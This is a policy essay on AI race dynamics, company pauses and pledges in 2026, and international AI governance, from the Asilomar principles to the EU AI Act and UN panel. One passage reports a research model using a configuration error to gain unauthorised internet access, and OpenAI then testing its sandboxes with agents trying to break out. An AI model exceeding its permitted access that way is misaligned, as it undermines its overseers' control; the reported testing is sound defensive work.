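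They add that the race may never end, so a company would have to keep ahead of its competitors year after year. A single delay would then do it less harm, because it could catch up later. Companies would also have repeated chances to respond to a competitor's restraint by holding back themselves. Those chances disappear if one company gets so far ahead that the others can no longer respond.

### Restraint in 2026

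Companies' public statements are weak evidence of whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a different game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everyone else to slow down. Their behavior when they might have to slow down alone is better evidence, and there were several such cases in 2026.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race model, in which the size of the lead determines how many precautions the leader can take without falling behind.

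OpenAI, by contrast, stopped some of its training twice. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

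OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also argued for shared standards, because it could not know what standards its rivals applied. But both pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own security, so it had reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals did. The pauses are therefore weak tests of its willingness to hold back.

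In August, between the two pauses, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that no formal agreement bound the AI companies in this way. That difference matters, since a driver can slow down without falling behind only because officials show everyone the same flag and punish those who ignore it.

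Employees of the companies also applied pressure with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, linked to in an essay on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The plan had three steps. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which a company can do alone. The second, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, needed the rest of the industry, and the third needed other governments.

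*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If so, the race would continue inside the laboratories, where Amodei thought much of the danger lay.

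In November, Anthropic went further and delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The company also said that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

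The delay was only partial, because smaller experiments continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic did, however, move dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, UA.News reports. It is also unclear whether rivals held back similarly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile piece on a partisan site, counts four releases of Google's Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Even if the count is right, Google made those releases before Anthropic announced its delay, so they can't show how Google would respond to it.

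These cases don't fit the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which no company would give up six weeks of a lead it measures in months. They also give little reason to hope that voluntary restraint can go very far, because the pauses lasted days or weeks, and the company that paused longest no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI but found that neither had given outside evaluators the full access that employees have. He attributed this to the cost and inconvenience of protecting commercial secrets. A company that grants such access alone reveals more about its own methods than it learns about its competitors'.

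By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei wanted a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times the length of Anthropic's own, and argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Companies may need the government even if they are willing to act together, because a court could treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, although the companies had since signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

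A federal law would largely solve the problem between American companies, since each would know that the others faced the same delay, but it would not bind companies elsewhere. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If he is right, the United States could slow down alone for some months and stay ahead, but not for the decades that Barnett and Scher think the necessary research could take. The blogger thezvi thinks the lead is larger. A larger lead would give the United States more time to slow down, but it would face the same problem once that lead was gone.

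### Do customers, courts and investors already reward safety?

Companies may well need less outside help than the arguments so far imply. Buyers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, courts make companies pay for damage, and a bad reputation lasts. Askell and colleagues accept that a company with informed customers and a long time horizon has good reasons to invest in safety. Such a company might test its systems carefully even if its rivals did not.

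They doubt that these incentives are strong enough for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't reward the safer one. Many of the people at risk aren't customers at all. For example, a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack can harm people who have never used it. Liability could make the developer pay for some of this harm, but only after it happens, and no court can recover more than a company owns. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and thinks that neither is enough alone.

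Amodei also believes in a "Race to the Top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for good practices to spread, though the evidence is his own account, and thezvi suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. It should work best for practices that require little sacrifice or are visible to recruits, and less well for a delay of several months, which requires more sacrifice and is hard to observe from outside.

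Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading is poor evidence that investors will tolerate delays, especially as a broker recommended the shares and the company joined a major stock index on the same day. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down may even benefit the laboratories financially, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. If he is right, restraint costs the companies less than they claim, which would make agreement easier.

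### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is itself dangerous. Politicians and executives who believe they are in a race have a reason to skip precautions and avoid public debate, even if their supposed rivals are not racing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own work, where they often assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they caution that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

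In the race model, if hostile language raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would have to cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.2, even though nobody's technology had changed. Amodei's own argument against a full pause, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", could have such an effect abroad. But better language would not remove the commercial rewards for being first, and companies were already competing for those before anyone published a model of the race.

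Others object that calls for restraint suit the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race would turn out badly, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself. A leader does benefit if everyone slows down together, because its lead becomes safer. The presidential adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape rules that they can afford to follow and small ones can't. These objections are good reasons to have someone other than the leading companies write the rules, but they don't show that a company could safely slow down alone.

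Some industry leaders reject a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei and Altman that one was necessary, although his company would lose orders if developers trained fewer models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). The delay is fair evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product without an agreement, but it is less reassuring about how long a company will do so while others continue.

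Holdouts also make companies that would prefer restraint less willing to exercise it. Suppose a company in the assurance game has four main rivals, and one rival racing would harm it as much as all four racing. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only about 66 per cent, just below the two-thirds at which restraint becomes the company's better choice.

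## How have shared principles spread, and have they changed behaviour?

A company that would hold back if its rivals did needs a reason to expect they will. Shared principles could provide that reason if enough companies and governments adopted and followed them. Companies and governments have adopted such principles quickly since 2017, but there is much less evidence that the principles have changed anyone's behaviour.

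### How norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the life of a norm. In the first, emergence, a few committed people ("norm entrepreneurs") try to persuade governments that some conduct is unacceptable, usually by working through an organisation. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and used it to promote the idea that armies should spare medics and the wounded.

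Once norm entrepreneurs have persuaded enough governments, a cascade begins, in which other states adopt the norm quickly, even without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to appear legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach about 20 states, and some 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years. Cascades rarely start before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also matters whether these include the critical states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose.

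In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without thinking about it. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Professional training helps people internalise some norms, such as when it teaches doctors to value life above all else. Many norms never reach this stage, and in 1998 nobody could predict which ones would.

For AI, the Future of Life Institute is a norm entrepreneur. The United States and China are critical states because most companies that build frontier models are based there. A declaration signed by every other country would not stop either country from building an unsafe model.

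Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest detecting a norm that people sometimes break by looking at whether those who break it feel obliged to explain themselves. In the 1990s, the United States kept land mines in South Korea but took trouble to justify them, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had objected to land mines.

### The Asilomar principles in California

The Asilomar principles received their strongest government endorsement in California. In 2018 State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced ACR 215, a resolution supporting the 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. The Senate adopted it by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). Such a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and creates no duties.

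People supported it for different reasons. Kiley said it would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI, while the Future of Life Institute's policy lead hoped for norms that would counteract race dynamics.

Five years later another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) records that no organisation registered support or opposition, and that the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023. On 23 August the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee, where it stayed until the session ended, and CalMatters lists it as failed. AGORA's unreviewed entry lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the legislative session ended that day, so the enactment date is probably a mistake.

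Opposition probably doesn't explain why ACR 96 failed, since nobody had voted against it. Legislators were also still willing to endorse principles. Open States' *SCR 17* (2023) shows that on the day the Assembly passed ACR 96, it also passed a resolution backing the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which completed its passage nine days later. By then the Asilomar list was competing with newer ones.

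A bolder California resolution urged the US government to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth. CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023) shows that the resolution never got past its first committee. All three resolutions quoted the Asilomar principles, so the principles clearly influenced them, but none of the resolutions required anyone to act.

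### From the OECD to the Paris Call

Asilomar's influence is harder to establish elsewhere. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted five AI principles, on inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. Several resemble Asilomar principles, but drafters who had never read the Asilomar list could have reached the same ideas through human rights law or engineering ethics.

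The influence of the OECD's text is well documented. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed AI principles that it described as drawn from the OECD's. The European Union later based its AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's. In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a longer recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not a member at the time.

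These texts were about AI in general. The Bletchley Declaration focused on frontier models. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it at a summit in England. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made their own promises, which 20 eventually signed. They promised to assess the risks of their models, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

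Agreement among governments did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 states, including China and India, signed a statement calling for open, inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. India hosted another summit in February 2026.

Two more voluntary texts followed that autumn. On 29 September Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor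 or testing method, so each company could choose its own. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

On 9 November, political leaders and company executives signed the Paris Call for AI Security at a meeting convened by French president Emmanuel Macron. Under its terms, described in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose the known risks of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The French presidency's announcement gave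 no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands were the first heads of state and government to sign. The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither critical state was among them. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI were also on the first Paris list, so Google, Meta and xAI had made different promises from Mistral and Microsoft, which were only on the Paris list.

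Later in November, Macron told a UN-backed summit in Barbados that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. According to dpa-AFX, he argued there that companies should have to accept its principles to enter markets. That would give the Paris Call the penalty it lacks, at least in countries whose markets companies need.

### What the texts agree on, and what they leave out

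*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies. No principle appeared in all of them. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only six mentioned solidarity.

These counts overstate the agreement. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. For example, two governments can both endorse fairness when one means treating every loan applicant equally and the other means approving applicants from each ethnic group at the same rate, two standards that a lender often cannot meet at once.

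The Asilomar ideas that would most constrain powerful developers have spread the least. Neither the OECD principles nor UNESCO's recommendation has a rule on arms races or on who may build superintelligence. One likely reason is that leading states would have to give something up under a rule against racing, whereas they can endorse transparency and settle the details later. Superintelligence also seemed remote to most officials in 2019. The Beijing AI Principles, published that year by a government-backed Chinese research academy, were an exception, calling for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and for research on the risks of superintelligence.

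Some of the missing ideas have since returned. The signatories at Bletchley acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and evaluations under the Paris Call are to cover loss of control. The word "superintelligence" has returned too. On the day of the White House accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, but this usage covers AI in general, not just the systems that principle 23 was about. As reported, neither the accord nor the Paris Call limits how fast companies or states may develop AI.

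The Asilomar list's broad commitments to transparency and fairness have therefore spread in a cascade, at least on paper. Its ideas about racing and superintelligence are still at the emergence stage, and campaigners are trying to persuade governments to adopt them.

### Do people act differently after reading a code?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, affects how people respond to ethical problems at work. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who read 11 short stories that posed such problems and chose how to respond. The researchers told one group to consider the code and gave the control group no such instruction. They observed no effect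 on the answers.

This is good evidence that a well-written text will not change decisions by itself, but weaker evidence that codes are useless. With 168 people in two equal groups, a study would reliably detect only shifts of about 20 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question, so it could miss a modest effect. The participants were also responding to imaginary cases, with no colleagues to disapprove and no employer to discipline them. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm to work mainly through that kind of pressure.

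### Have companies kept their promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

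The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 per cent, but many got that credit automatically because they made no audio or image models. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

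A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Some of the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Others, such as the data supplier Scale AI, mostly do not develop models whose weights would need protecting.

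A high score does not show that the promise had any effect. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already closer to meeting the commitments. If so, the promises described what the companies already did and changed little. To find out, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed, and the White House did not ask for that information.

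The Seoul commitments offer a slightly better test because one of them is easy to check. Signatories pledged to publish a safety framework, which explains how a company will find and limit severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one. Of the 12 that had, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so before the summit, so at most nine published because of the pledge. Even so, this is the most plausible case of a pledge changing what companies do.

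Publishing a framework doesn't commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with scores ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company that matched its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so the field's immaturity doesn't fully explain the low scores, though the standard may be harsh for a young industry.

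Most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. Several companies measure their risks relative to those of competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. This norm is still weak, judged by whether those who depart from it feel obliged to explain themselves.

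The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. For the July 2026 edition, the latest as of early December, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. "Existential safety" in the table means preparation for risks as severe as human extinction.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
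| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded before, four received lower grades this time and only Meta improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the grades depend on the judgement of a panel that includes several researchers with strong fears about advanced AI, and that the institute campaigns for tighter controls. Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the method penalised companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards.

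The index also found, with less reliance on opinion, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. All four have also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their technology. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out building weapons, but the company removed that promise in February 2025. Keeping these promises meant losing time to rivals or giving up government contracts, whereas the promise to publish a framework, which most of the Seoul signatories kept, required mainly some staff time.

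The institute uses the index to apply the kind of praise and criticism that drives a cascade, hoping that public grades will make companies compete on safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and that five of the nine had answered it after almost no interest at first. But answering a questionnaire is a small step, and so far more grades have fallen than risen.

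### Can principles prepare the way for law?

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that weak results were to be expected. Many AI guidelines borrow their form from medical ethics, but medicine has four things that AI development lacks. First, doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and the law requires doctors to put it first, whereas a developer's employer must also satisfy its investors. Second, doctors have a long professional tradition of good practice. Third, they have proven ways to turn principles into decisions, such as hospital ethics committees. Fourth, doctors can lose their licence to practise if they behave badly, but training a model requires no licence. Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on broad principles can hide deep political disagreement.

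Much of the later evidence fits his argument. The ACM experiment tested a code of ethics without the institutions that support such codes in medicine, and the code had no visible effect. No outside body enforced the companies' promises to pause, and four companies weakened theirs.

Defenders of soft law reply that it was never meant to work alone. It gives governments an agreed vocabulary and lets them try out duties before making them compulsory. States took 18 years to turn most of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into two treaties. Safety frameworks, which began as company policy and became a pledge at Seoul in 2024, have moved into law faster. As Stelling and colleagues describe, European rules now refer to them, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish one. The California law allows fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their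 own frameworks, which gives them a new reason to keep those frameworks vague. It remains unclear what would count as a violation.

The reply is consistent with Mittelstadt, who claimed only that principles are insufficient by themselves. The actual dispute is over whether soft law leads to binding rules sooner or gives governments an excuse to delay them. The White House accord could do either. Its signatories agreed to develop common standards that might later become law. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to "police yourselves", and a government that has secured a promise of self-policing may feel less need to legislate.

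California turned the pledge to publish a framework into state law within a year and a half of the Seoul summit. Its legislature had also endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles in 2018, but that led only to a second resolution, which failed. One probable reason for the difference is that officials can easily check whether a company has published a document, but not whether it has followed the Asilomar principles.

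## Which binding rules and international bodies already exist?

California can fine a developer that violates its own safety framework, but no international body can. The nearest international equivalent is the European Union's AI Act, which covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A treaty on AI and human rights has 21 signatories, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. Other international bodies collect evidence, test models and write standards, but they cannot make companies cooperate.

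### A treaty waiting for ratifications

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. A framework convention sets principles and a decision-making body and leaves detailed duties to later protocols.

States that ratify this convention must ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, a government that used AI to decide who received disability benefits would have to assess the risks, keep records and give people a way to challenge a decision. States must also consider whether to ban particular uses. The convention does not limit how capable an AI system may be or require anyone to test a frontier model before release.

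The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed only one, by the European Union on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the other four ratifications must come from member states. The convention cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even four more in November could not have brought it into force by December.

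The convention's signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, discusses why they have been slow to ratify. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new national laws, whereas a signature is enough to show support for human rights. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Under the general law of treaties, though, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

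Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how states carry it out. Portfolio points out that this body will not be a court or have the power to impose sanctions. It could still develop shared expectations about what the principles require, which may be another reason for governments to hesitate.

States do not have to apply the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI to activities that protect their national security, which limits what it could do about frontier models. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a blanket exemption and notes that it applies whatever kind of organisation does the work. A private laboratory that built a model for an intelligence agency could therefore be exempt along with the agency. Such work must still comply with international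 law, but the convention adds no further check.

Second, states can choose how to deal with private companies. They must apply the convention's principles to public authorities and to companies acting for those authorities. For all other companies, the European Commission (2025) explains, a state can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". In the three declarations recorded in October, Norway said it will apply the principles and obligations to private actors directly, the EU said it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them. Most frontier models come from private companies, so the convention's effect would depend largely on each state's choice.

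These concessions may have made it easier for governments to sign. They have not yet persuaded any state to ratify.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a domestic law that also applies to some providers outside the EU. A foreign provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must normally appoint a representative there, so that officials have someone to contact.

Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they built and tested the models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release their models openly are exempt from some of these requirements.

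Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP). The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

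Independent experts, with help from companies and campaigners, wrote a code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties. It covers four main dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. When the Commission first listed the signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among them. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law and show its compliance in some other way.

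For the first year the Commission could not penalise providers for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

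These powers are much stronger than anything in the voluntary accords. The Commission does not have to rely on a company's account of its model, and a fine of that size might outweigh the gain from skipping a test. But by early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will use them.

The Act may also change what companies do outside the EU. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), legal scholar Anu Bradford describes how companies often follow EU rules worldwide because separate versions of a product would cost more. The effect seems likely to hold for frontier models, since a developer trains a model once at great expense, and a safety evaluation done for the EU is just as informative about the same model used elsewhere. The effect is weaker for measures that a company can apply by region, such as filters or labels. A company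 can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some models that process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

The EU AI Act has two large gaps. It excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It also applies mainly to models that a provider puts on the market, so models used internally get little or no EU supervision, though lawyers disagree about how far the duties apply before release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that offer none.

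### Two scientific panels and a dialogue

Governments need some agreement about what AI can do before they can agree on rules for it. Two international groups of experts now review the evidence, and Yoshua Bengio, who attended the Asilomar conference, helps lead both.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute, advised by a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage those risks. It makes no policy recommendations, and nobody has to act on it.

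The second group, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers AI more broadly. The UN General Assembly has mandated it to produce one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the panel has 40 members from 37 countries. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that they serve for three years, independently of governments and companies.

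The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which include the science of AI, economics, security, human rights and child safety. One of the panel's main findings is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel also found that most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.

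The panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This makes the report hard to dismiss as the view of one camp, but it also adds to the delay. If a new model showed a dangerous ability in a few tests, the panel might have to wait for more studies, and by then the model could be in wide use. The panel also cannot require a company to hand over unpublished results.

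In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, describes another tension facing the panel. Scientists need freedom from political influence if people are to trust their conclusions, while governments need assessments that take political realities into account. He says scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity have sometimes met both needs. The American vote against the panel is a poor start toward that balance, since many of the companies the panel studies are based in the United States.

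The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and others compare their approaches. The UN scheduled the first one for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. All 193 UN members can take part, including the many that have no seat at the G7 or the OECD, but the meeting cannot adopt binding rules. The General Assembly limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI. The AI Act also excludes military AI, as does the Council of Europe convention in practice. None of the four covers an arms race between governments, the subject of Asilomar's principle 18.

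### Tests, questionnaires and standards

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which employ technical staff to test advanced models. The British one became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU formed an international network of these bodies. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

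The network's members compare methods and run tests together. In their first joint exercise, they tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, partly to see how much small differences in method changed the results. This work helps prepare for any agreement, because governments that measure the same model differently could not agree on whether it had crossed a limit. But the network cannot require a company to submit a model or delay its release. Most access to unreleased models depends on voluntary arrangements between a company and a national institute. China is not a member, although Chinese research institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025.

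In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as finding risks before release and reporting misuse afterwards. Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD has invited companies since February 2025 to answer a questionnaire about how they carry out these actions, and it publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The shared questions make the answers easier to compare, but the OECD does not audit them, so readers may be unable to tell whether a company is careful or just writes well.

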